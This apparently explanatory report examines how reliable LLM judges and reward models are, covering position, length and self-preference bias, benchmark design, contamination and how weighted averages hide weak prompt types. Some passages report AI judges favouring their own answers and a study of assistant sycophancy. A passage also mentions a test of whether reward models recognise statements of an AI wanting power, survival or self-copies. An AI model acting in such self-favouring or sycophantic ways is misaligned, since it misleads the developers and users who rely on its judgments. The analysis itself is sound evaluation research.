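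The 85.9% average leaves out comparisons where either judge changed its verdict when the responses swapped places. It also hides weaker agreement on some of the most important attributes. When the judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about harmfulness, but only 64.2% about factual accuracy and 66.0% about whether the final answer was correct. Some of their disagreements are therefore about facts, so at least one judge must be wrong in those cases.

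Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute contributed to a judge's choices. The weights were stable within each judge but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.609. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These weights describe patterns in the judges' choices and may not match the computation inside the models.

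The researchers then kept each judge's attribute comparisons but fitted new weights to the reference labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmark criteria. On pairs held out from the fitting, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset with very predictable labels reduced the average gain to 4 points. A judge can therefore gain several points of agreement without getting better at comparing responses on particular attributes.

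### Position

In their 2023 test with two answers from the same model, Zheng and colleagues tried two judges besides GPT-4. The test is hard because the answers were deliberately similar.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

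Zheng and colleagues suspected that the cause might be the training data or the way these models process text from left to right, but left the question open. Much of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it favoured the second answer more often than the first.

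Position can change a win rate considerably. If GPT-4's consistent verdicts were split evenly between the two answers, the answer shown first would win 62.5% of the comparisons (32.5% plus 30%), even though the same model wrote both.

Some newer judges are more consistent on close pairs, but not all. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models judge pairs of similarly good responses in both orders. For pairs that didn't include the judge's own response, they recorded how often the judge chose a designated response in both orders. A perfectly consistent judge would do this for about half of the pairs, so doubling the figure gives a rough estimate of consistency. This gives about 87% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 67% for Grok 4 Fast and 1% for the very small Llama 3.2 3B. *JudgeProfile* excludes two of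 its 21 judges from the 85.9% figure because of severe position bias.

### Length

A judge is biased toward length if it rewards length that adds nothing or values length more than people do. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily bias, since they often contain more useful information.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds no information. They took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list at the start. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

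*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how an answer's length affects its ranking by eight current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers accounted for which model had written it and where it appeared in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the gain was between 1.66 and 3.00 places.

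These figures don't show how much of the gain the longer answers deserved, because completeness was one of the judging criteria and a longer answer can be more complete. Measuring the second kind of length bias, valuing length more than people do, requires human verdicts on the same answers. If people choose the longer answer on 55 of 100 pairs and a judge chooses it on 70, the judge must disagree with people on at least 15 pairs, so its agreement rate can't exceed 85%.

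### A preference for its own answers

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues didn't conclude that the models favoured themselves, because the data were limited, both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. A model can also choose its own answer because it is better.

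To try to remove the effect of quality, Yang and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade responses to 100 tasks from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The researchers treated two responses as equally good if their average grades differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. They then measured how often each judge chose its own response in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated response by another model.

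LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own responses. It consistently chose them in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for the designated responses, a difference of 30.7 points. The difference was 22.6 points for DeepSeek V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite tendency, at −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three showed no clear preference. The quality of a model's own responses had no clear relationship to its bias.

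The subtraction probably doesn't also remove general preferences for style, although the researchers say it does. Each response by another model is equally likely to be the designated one, so a preference for long answers doesn't raise the baseline. A judge that prefers long answers and writes the longest ones will therefore still appear to favour itself. The results also depend on the two models that decided which responses were equally good. In a check on 1,000 deliberately difficult responses, their decisions matched human groupings for 79.8% of pairs.

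Ansari and colleagues instead compared how different judges ranked the same answer. On average, each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did. The mean difference was 1.22 places across all eight models, with 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

A model's win rate for its own answers can be a misleading measure of how much it favors them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges usually ranked them first too. Qwen 3.5 122B's answers were among the weakest, and it ranked them above only 30.2% of competing answers, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

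Hiding the models' names did not reduce the average bias, which was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them on the same 200 questions. Judges may be responding to familiar style, formatting or reasoning, which are still visible without the names. Models from the same developer may share these features. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that also process images, found signs that models based on Alibaba's Qwen favor one another.

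Doctors had not finished reviewing the medical answers, so a judge that disagreed with the other seven might still have been closer to the doctors' view. Self-preference matters most when the judge or a closely related model is one of the models being compared. A judge's agreement rate on answers from unrelated models might not reveal it.

### The same wrong score three times

Developers can easily check whether a judge repeats its own verdicts, but this doesn't test whether the verdicts match people's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models grade 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%. Their scores' correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively.

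Llama 3 8B also scored the answers 23 points too high on average. Averaging repeated evaluations would barely reduce this error, because nearly every repetition gave the same score.

The human scores were highly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.967 between two people, so disagreement among the people doesn't explain the result. The study shows that a judge can be consistent and still disagree with people. But it tested small, older judges on answers from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so it provides little evidence about how often this happens with current leading models.

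Repeating an identical prompt is also a fairly easy test of consistency. In Zhang's study, Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers under different prompts, and the average kappa between prompts was only 0.62.

### What the remedies fix

Showing each pair in both orders controls for position bias but not for length bias or self-preference, which affect both orders equally. Zheng and colleagues found that adding three example judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They warned that higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy.

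Giving the judge a reference answer helps when the question has a correct answer. In a test on ten mathematics questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to solve the problem before grading reduced the number to 6, although it sometimes copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference, the number fell to 3. A reference is less useful for a poem or personal advice, where a good response can look very different from the reference. A mistaken reference could also lead the judge to reject correct answers.

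Giving judges more detailed criteria has had mixed results in reducing self-preference. Yang and colleagues asked four judges with strong self-preference to choose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average drop for the other three must have been much smaller, between 10% and 19% depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. In the medical study, giving judges five criteria made little difference to self-preference, which was 1.22 places with the criteria and 1.26 without. However, those judges still ranked the answers by overall judgment and didn't have to follow their scores on the criteria.

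A panel of judges can dilute one model's peculiarities. If all eight medical judges had equal votes, GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.94-place preference for its own answer would move that answer's average rank by about 0.37 places. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels with models from different developers, but didn't test whether such panels agree better with doctors. The grading-scale study offers some evidence that they might. On the 0–5 scale, the average grade from six models had an ICC of 0.853 with the human average, higher than any single model's.

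Panels of judges don't correct errors that their members share. In the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, the three judges agreed with one another 94% to 96% of the time when ties were excluded, but agreed with people only 83% to 87% of the time. The sets of votes differ somewhat, so the gap is approximate, but it suggests that the judges often made the same choice when people chose differently. A majority vote among the judges would keep that choice.

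## What changes when the test set changes?

The same reward model can be right on 94% of one group of pairs and 55% of another, even when both groups come from the same rating project. Its accuracy depends on how different the responses are, how the researchers obtained them and how many responses they show at once. It can also depend on whether the model saw similar pairs in training.

### How far apart are the two responses?

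In 2023, Meta trained two reward models for its assistant Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Raters wrote a prompt, compared two responses from different variants of the assistant, and rated how much better the one they chose was. Meta could therefore calculate the reward models' accuracy separately for pairs with a clear winner and pairs that were close.

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
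|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

On the closest pairs, all four results are only a few points above the 50% that guessing would give.

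The 64.5% in the first row depends heavily on the mix of pairs. If it is the average over all the safety pairs, at most 24% of them can have been "significantly better", and at least 56% must have come from the two groups whose responses were rated closest in quality. On a test set made up only of "significantly better" and "better" pairs, in a ratio of nine to one, the same model would have scored 92.5%.

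Close pairs are harder for the model, but their labels are also less reliable. Meta found that raters agreed with one another more often when the responses differed more. The 55.3% therefore partly reflects the raters' uncertainty.

Only 18% of the pairs in Meta's safety data had a safe response that the rater preferred to an unsafe one. Both responses were safe in 47% of pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta left out pairs in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer safer responses. If Meta filtered the test pairs the same way, it removed cases in which a safety model would probably have disagreed with the rater.

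Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on MT-Bench when they compared whole models. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on pairs of models with similar win rates and nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs. Their overall figure of 85% therefore depends on which six models they chose. Five of the 15 pairings included LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as an assistant and won at most 15% of its comparisons in any category. With six equally strong models, the same judge might have agreed with people closer to 70% of the time.

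### Where do the pairs come from?

Some researchers write the pairs themselves. To evaluate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Askell and colleagues wrote about 50 pairs for each quality and about 50 more for other behaviour. Scores from a test set this small are imprecise. One pair changes a category's score by about two percentage points, and an overall score of 86% has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

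The writers also had to decide which response was better, which can depend on the assistant. Askell and colleagues considered their honesty comparisons' failure to account for how much the assistant knew a major weakness. In the earlier example about American elections, apologising for not knowing the answer is honest if the model doesn't know how the elections work, but a current model that gave the same reply would usually be understating what it knows.

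The scoring method mattered on this test set too. The first models tested on it were ordinary language models, which assign probabilities to text but don't give responses a score. Askell and colleagues treated a model as choosing the response with the higher value of

log(P(response | question) ÷ P(response)).

This method measures how much the question raises the probability of the response. A more common method averages the probabilities of the tokens (pieces of words) in each response. The researchers found that their choice of method significantly affected the results, especially since the responses could differ greatly in length.

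Other researchers keep only pairs on which people agree. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, used Crowdsourced Harmlessness, a set of 500 comparisons. For each one, four crowdworkers independently chose the same response as more harmless. As with the unanimous labels discussed earlier, this rule leaves out most disputed pairs.

A model can do well on such a set and still struggle with less obvious problems. Kundu and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the choices of another AI instructed to prefer whatever was best for humanity. Even the smaller ones did rather well on Crowdsourced Harmlessness. The researchers then tested whether the models could recognise statements in which an assistant expresses a wish for power, survival or copies of itself. The smaller models struggled with most of these traits, and performance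 jumped at the largest size, 175 billion parameters. Someone who looked only at the first test could have concluded that a small model was good enough.

Pairs can also come from ordinary use. PPE Preference has 16,038 pairs, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Its human verdicts come from Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask about whatever they like, so the set includes close pairs and matters of taste. This makes it a more direct test of human preferences than pairs chosen for their clear labels, but scores on it are probably lower.

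PPE also has a correctness set with 2,555 prompts and 32 responses to each. Its labels come from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. If a user prefers an elegant solution with a wrong result, a judge that agrees with the user is marked right on a preference set but wrong on a correctness set. Both scores are often called accuracy, but only the preference score measures agreement with people's choices.

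### Polished mistakes

RM-Bench, from 2024, tests whether a reward model can identify the correct response regardless of how well it is presented. It pairs a correct response with one that contains a deliberate error, and presents both in plainer and more polished styles. The correct response is more polished in the easy comparisons, the styles match in the normal ones, and the wrong response is more polished in the hard ones. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) lists 129 prompts for chat, 529 for mathematics, 228 for code and 441 for safety.

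A judge that looked only at polish would score 100% on the easy comparisons, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones, while one that ignored polish would score the same on all three. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) includes published results for 14 reward models, four of which appear here.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 67.6% |
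| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 72.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

The first model scores below chance on the hard comparisons. The correct and incorrect content is the same in the easy and hard comparisons, so its 47-point drop comes from presentation. InternLM2 does worse than the first model on the easy comparisons but has a higher average because it less often chooses a wrong answer for its polish.

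People often find well-presented answers easier to use, so preferring them isn't a mistake in itself. RM-Bench tests whether a judge lets presentation outweigh an error. The best newer models make this mistake much less often, and the last one in the table scores only about four points lower on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones.

### RewardBench and its successor

*RewardBench*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, was one of the first test sets made for reward models. It has almost 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. According to the paper's abstract, some pairs have "subtle, but verifiable reasons" to prefer one response, such as a bug or an incorrect fact in the other.

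A high score on RewardBench doesn't guarantee a high score on RM-Bench, even though the two draw on the same pool of prompts. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists results on both for 16 reward models and judges.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4% | 67.7% |
| SteerLM-RM-70B | 88.8% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 72.5% |
| RIGHTDIFF-Qwen3-8B | 86.1% | 76.1% |
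| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 74.4% |

SteerLM comes second among the 16 models on RewardBench and last on RM-Bench. The two benchmarks put only 58 of the 120 pairs of models (48%) in the same order, about what one would expect from two unrelated rankings.

The benchmarks agree much better on a different group of models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a correlation of 0.98 between RewardBench and RM-Bench scores for 17 reward models they trained themselves. They chose these models to cover a wide range of scores, and any sensible test can tell a very weak model from a strong one. The 16 models in the other comparison come from different developers and use different methods, and most of their RewardBench scores are within ten points of each other.

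RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., ICLR 2026) has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are real, previously unreleased questions from people who had agreed to share their chats with AI models, whereas most of the first version's prompts came from existing evaluations. In all but one part of the new benchmark, the reward model has to find the one good response among four. The final score is the simple average of the scores in six subject areas.

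Malik and colleagues used a different method to decide what counts as good in each area. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate. For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked whether the response complied. The researchers checked every mathematics and safety item by hand. For one area, they had a language model change the question slightly and used answers to the changed questions as the three bad responses.

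Malik and colleagues didn't base these labels on votes on which response people like better, because they considered preferences subjective and wanted scores that would predict how useful a reward model is in practice. But deciding what is correct can also be subjective. One safety item asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The response labeled good refuses, and the other three are guides. Many users would presumably prefer one of the guides, and a judge that predicted their choice would get the item wrong.

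The exception to the one-in-four format is a set of 102 questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have several equally good answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the gaps among the correct answers. Unlike the tests that drop ties, this one checks whether a model gives similar scores to equally good answers.

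A study can change a benchmark's test set and still report results under the benchmark's name. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the tie questions and sets aside another 500 prompts to develop its judging instructions, so its RewardBench 2 results cover only 1,263 of the 1,865 prompts. These results can't be compared directly with official scores.

### One right answer among four

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. Choosing among four responses instead of two lowers scores by itself, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the new questions are much harder.

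Suppose a reward model gives the good response a higher score than any particular bad one 90% of the time. To pick the good response from four, it has to win all three comparisons. If the three results are independent, it succeeds

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

of the time. The score falls by 17 points although the model and the difficulty of each comparison haven't changed.

The results aren't fully independent, because all three comparisons involve the same good response. If the model badly underrates that response, it will probably lose all three. For example, a model that guesses at random wins each comparison half the time, which would give 12.5% if the results were independent, but it picks the good response 25% of the time.

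If we don't assume independence, a model with 90% accuracy on individual comparisons could score anywhere from 70% to 90% with four responses. It scores 70% if it never gets more than one comparison wrong on the same prompt, and 90% if it gets all three wrong whenever it gets one wrong. A score of 75% with four responses could correspond to anything from 75% to about 92% on individual comparisons. The change in format could therefore explain anywhere from none to nearly all of a 20-point drop.

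Correcting for chance doesn't solve this problem. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, 90% with two responses becomes 0.80, while 72.9% with four becomes 0.64. To measure how much harder the new questions are, a researcher would need to calculate accuracy on the individual comparisons within each group of four.

The lower chance level is still useful because, as Malik and colleagues point out, it leaves more room to distinguish weak models from guessing and strong models from one another. But a reader needs to know the chance level for each part of a test, and it can be an unusual figure. In one of the tests Kundu and colleagues used, guessing gives 45% because a few questions have more than one wrong option.

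### What are the best current scores?

The best RewardBench 2 average in Malik and colleagues' published results is 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. *Skill-RM* (2026) appears to mark the same score as second best in its comparison, so at least one newer system has probably passed it. On RM-Bench, the highest score in *Patterning in Practice* is the 96.0% in the table above.

The highest score on the original RewardBench is harder to establish. Chen and colleagues list a top score of 90.4%, but they omit the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. They also claim the best overall results on RewardBench and RM-Bench, although their own model's 76.1% on RM-Bench is almost 20 points below the best Skywork result. Malik and colleagues report that leading models on the original RewardBench score at least 20 points lower on the second version. If that holds for models that score about 75% on the second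 version, they score about 95% or more on the original.

No single type of model is best on all the tests. *Skill-RM* also compares several models on a third benchmark, JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise the factually and logically correct response.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
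| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5% | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.1% |
| RRM-32B | 70.1% | 85.4% | 76.0% |

INF-ORM beats RRM-32B by 6.4 points on RewardBench 2 but trails it by 10 points on RM-Bench. RM-R1 scores 83.9% on RM-Bench and only 56.1% on JudgeBench. A developer who reported only one of these results could make a model look much better or worse.

### Has the model already seen the test?

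A reward model can score well because its training data contained the test pairs or the same prompts with other responses, which researchers call contamination. It can also score well because it was trained on very similar pairs from the same source. This is often legitimate, but the score may not carry over to other users or other kinds of prompts.

Contamination inflates a score more when more test items overlap with the training data. If a model is right on 80% of new pairs and 100% of pairs it has memorised, an overlap of 10% raises its score to 82%, and an overlap of 30% raises it to 86%. A two-point gain can easily change which model is first on a leaderboard.

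There is some evidence that developers have adapted to the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of the benchmark were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own, and suggested that this might be "metric capture". This could mean that developers trained on data similar to the benchmark's or kept whichever version of their model scored best on RewardBench. The other developers' models may also have differed more in design, so the pattern doesn't prove contamination.

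For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues checked that none of their prompts appeared in 20 widely used evaluations of language models. This prevents a reward model from doing well on both kinds of test because it had seen the same questions. The check doesn't rule out overlap with every developer's training data, and once the test set is public, later models may be trained on its prompts.

A reward model can score higher on test data that resembles its training data, even without contamination. Meta tested its reward models on six sets of human choices. Its helpfulness model's scores ranged from 62.8% on Meta's safety pairs to 80.0% on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The public data that Meta used in training included Stanford data, though the test pairs were presumably separate.

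Meta also tested SteamSHP-XL, a model by the researchers who created the Stanford dataset. It scored 75.7% on that dataset but only 34.2% on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Someone who saw only the Stanford result might have used the model to choose the safer of two answers, but it would usually have chosen the more harmful one.

### Old responses and current models

A fixed test set contains responses from models that existed when researchers built it. As assistants improve, a judge has to compare better answers that contain different mistakes, so its score on the old test set may no longer apply.

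Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the assistant starts producing new kinds of responses. It therefore collected new comparisons every week during one project, using the latest versions of the assistant, and held out 1,000 examples from each batch for testing.

Better answers can also be harder to compare. In 2022, Anthropic tested its reward model on only those pairs where the model had scored both responses above a threshold. The model's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Anthropic's possible explanations were that good answers may take more skill to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that two very good answers tend to be close in quality.

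Some of the mistakes in RewardBench 2 already look dated. In one mathematics item, a triangle has angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees, and the three bad responses call it obtuse, which would require an angle above 90 degrees. One bad response to a question about cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus", which doesn't exist. Malik and colleagues produced some of the bad factual responses by telling a model to make subtle mistakes. A judge that catches these errors may still miss those a current leading model makes, such as an unjustified step in a long proof.

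Old test sets are still useful for comparing judges, and a judge that misses simple mistakes probably shouldn't be trusted with harder ones. Keeping the responses fixed also shows whether judges are improving. But to estimate how often a judge will be right about a developer's newest assistant, the test needs responses from that assistant.

### Is it wrong to test on easy pairs?

Meta reasonably argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving an assistant. Preferring a dangerous or false answer to a good one can teach the assistant to behave badly, while choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers does little harm. The labels are also more reliable on clear pairs, so a disagreement with the label is more likely to be a mistake by the model. Meta trained its reward models to separate the scores of clearly different responses by a larger margin, which improved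 the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on those pairs.

The argument depends on how much worse an error on a clear pair is than an error on a close one, and on how often each kind of pair occurs. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are clear and 80 are very close, and Meta's safety model has the accuracy shown in the first table. It would make about 1.1 errors on the clear pairs (5.7% of 20) and about 36 on the close ones (44.7% of 80). Even if each error on a clear pair did ten times as much damage as one on a close pair, the errors on close pairs would still do about three times as much damage in total. The errors on clear pairs would do more total damage only if each were more than about 31 times as damaging.

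A ratio that high is easy to imagine for safety, because one set of working instructions for a weapon could be far worse than many slightly awkward refusals. It seems less likely for ordinary helpfulness, where small errors can add up if they all favour the same thing, such as length or flattery.

Easy pairs also become less representative as an assistant improves, because when nearly all its answers are acceptable, most choices are between similar ones. The same happens when a developer generates many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, as Meta did while training Llama 2. The reward model can easily eliminate the bad responses, but it may then have to choose among several good ones, where its accuracy could be much closer to 55% than to 94%.

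## How can a figure above ninety percent hide large differences between prompt types?

A headline figure is a weighted mean of a judge's agreement rates on different types of prompt:

headline = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ.

Here *a* is the agreement rate on one prompt type, *w* is that type's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Usually the weight is the type's share of the test set, so a rare type hardly affects the headline figure even if the judge does very badly on it.

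### A headline of 92.7%

Suppose a judge compares 2,000 pairs of responses and must pick a winner each time.

| Prompt type | Pairs | Share | Agreement | Contribution to headline | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 1,200 | 60% | 97% | 58.2 points | 36 |
| Clear refusals | 500 | 25% | 95% | 23.75 points | 25 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 10% | 80% | 8 points | 40 |
| Contested questions | 100 | 5% | 55% | 2.75 points | 45 |
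| All | 2,000 | 100% | 92.7% | 92.7 points | 146 |

On contested questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, the judge matches human preferences about as often as random guessing would. These questions make up 5% of the pairs but 31% of the disagreements.

The headline figure would be 92.45% if the judge guessed at random on the contested questions, and 94.95% if it matched every label on them. Going from guessing to perfect agreement on this type would therefore raise the figure by 2.5 points.

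More generally, a judge can have only 50% agreement with human preferences on any prompt type whose share of the test set is at most twice the judge's overall error rate. That means a type making up to 10% of the test set if overall agreement is 95%, or up to 20% if it is 90%.

### Counting items or counting categories

The 92.7% figure uses item weighting, in which every pair counts equally. Category weighting takes the simple mean of the four types' rates. For the same 2,000 verdicts, that gives (97 + 95 + 80 + 55) ÷ 4 = 81.75%, almost 11 points lower.

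Giving each category equal weight keeps a large prompt type from outweighing a small one, but the result depends on how the evaluator draws the categories. Dividing casual chat into four categories, with 97% agreement in each, raises the mean to 88.3%. Dividing contested questions into politics and ethics instead, with 55% agreement in each, lowers it to 76.4%.

With item weighting, the overall figure depends on the mix of prompts. If contested questions grow to 15% of the test set and casual chat shrinks to 50%, the figure falls from 92.7% to 88.5% with no change in the judge.

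RewardBench 2 uses category weighting. Malik and colleagues report scores by category, and the table below gives five of these category scores for strong systems from 2025. The last row shows the same scores with item weighting.

| Category (prompts) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475) | 84.6% | 87.2% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 82.7% |
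| Precise instruction following (160) | 66.3% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 37.2% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics (183) | 77.6% | 72.7% | 89.8% | 70.0% | 74.9% |
| Safety (450) | 96.7% | 91.3% | 88.1% | 95.8% | 89.5% |
| Focus (495) | 98.4% | 96.8% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 86.2% |
| Ties (102) | 81.2% | 90.1% | 81.1% | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| Category-weighted mean | 84.1% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Item-weighted mean | 88.7% | 86.7% | 80.4% | 83.0% | 81.1% |

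Focus tests whether a model can recognise the response that answers the question when the others answer a slightly different question. The item-weighted means are approximate because the ties score is not a simple accuracy.

Gemini 2.5 Pro beats QRM-Gemma by 2.8 points with category weighting and loses by 2.6 points with item weighting. Leaving out the ties questions doesn't change that result. Gemini is much better at mathematics and precise instructions, which have relatively few prompts, while QRM-Gemma is better at safety and focus, which together make up half the test set.

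A real system, QRM-Gemma, could also easily get an overall score above 90%. It scores 37.2% on precise instructions, only 12 points above the 25% expected from guessing. But if the test set were 5% precise instructions and 95% safety and focus prompts, with those two types in their current proportions relative to each other, it would score 92.7% overall, the same as the invented judge.

Two models with similar averages can have very different strengths. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on two collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork. The best Tulu-trained model averaged 63.5% and the best Skywork-trained model 66.7%. But the Tulu-trained model was 11 points better at factuality, and the Skywork-trained model was 22 points better at focus. A developer who chose the model with the higher average would get the one that is worse at catching factual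 errors.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one average

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sorted real users' prompts into 37 helpfulness and 12 harmlessness scenarios in *RMB*. They expected preferences to vary with the scenario. For example, people usually want a summary to be concise but may not want a concise story. A request for help with a violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while someone who mentions self-harm also needs a caring reply. A judge that applies one rule everywhere will therefore do better in some scenarios than in others.

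RMB tests each model on pairs of responses and on longer lists, where the model has to score one winner above all the others. The table has four models from 2024, plus DRM, a reward model from September 2026 that produces a range of possible scores for each response. DRM's results come from *Diffusion Reward Models*.

| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, lists |
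|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 81.4% | 63.9% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 76.4% | 70.5% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 66.1% | 53.6% | 29.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 65.3% | 72.1% | 47.2% | 56.1% |
| DRM | 80.8% | 74.0% | 65.7% | 61.2% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's 29.9% is low. Each list has at least three responses, so guessing could give the right answer up to a third of the time.

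In pairwise comparisons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 2.3 points on helpfulness and trails by 5 points on harmlessness. The two tie overall when harmlessness makes up about 32% of the average (2.3 ÷ 7.3), and GPT-4o leads when it makes up more. Weighting by scenario gives harmlessness 24% (12 of 49 scenarios), which would put Claude ahead by half a point. Weighting by prompt gives it about 32%, which makes the two practically equal. Weighting the two goals equally puts GPT-4o ahead by 1.4 points.

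These scores measure agreement with GPT-4, which graded the responses, so GPT-4o may have had an advantage as a related model. Zhou and colleagues asked people to compare a sample of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. On harmlessness pairs from the original RewardBench, agreement was 89.1%. Those pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, whereas RMB also includes pairs where both answers are harmless and one is better. A "harmlessness" category can therefore be easy in one benchmark and fairly hard in another.

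Averages with the same name can also include different kinds of comparisons. *Diffusion Reward Models* compares systems on "RMB Pairwise" and lists 78.0% for one version of DRM, 73.8% for GPT-4o and 64.6% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. The GPT-4o and ArmoRM figures are identical to the overall averages that Zhou and colleagues published, which include the harder lists as well as pairs. Using pairs only and weighting the two goals equally, GPT-4o has 81.5%, DRM about 77.4% and ArmoRM 72.5%. DRM's lead over ArmoRM shrinks from about 13 points to 5, and DRM falls about 4 points behind GPT-4o.

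### One judge in three kinds of conversation

In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to give way to users who disagree with them. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies and compared its judgments with human labels on 100 random samples from each of three settings. All the sampled replies came from DeepSeek-v3.

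| Setting | What the judge had to decide | Agreement with people | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Does the reply defend the position assigned to the assistant? | 98.4% | 0.917 | about 81% |
| Unethical queries | Does the reply challenge a stereotype implied by the user? | 86.4% | 0.690 | about 56% |
| False presuppositions | Does the reply correct a false belief built into the question? | 81.0% | 0.631 | about 49% |

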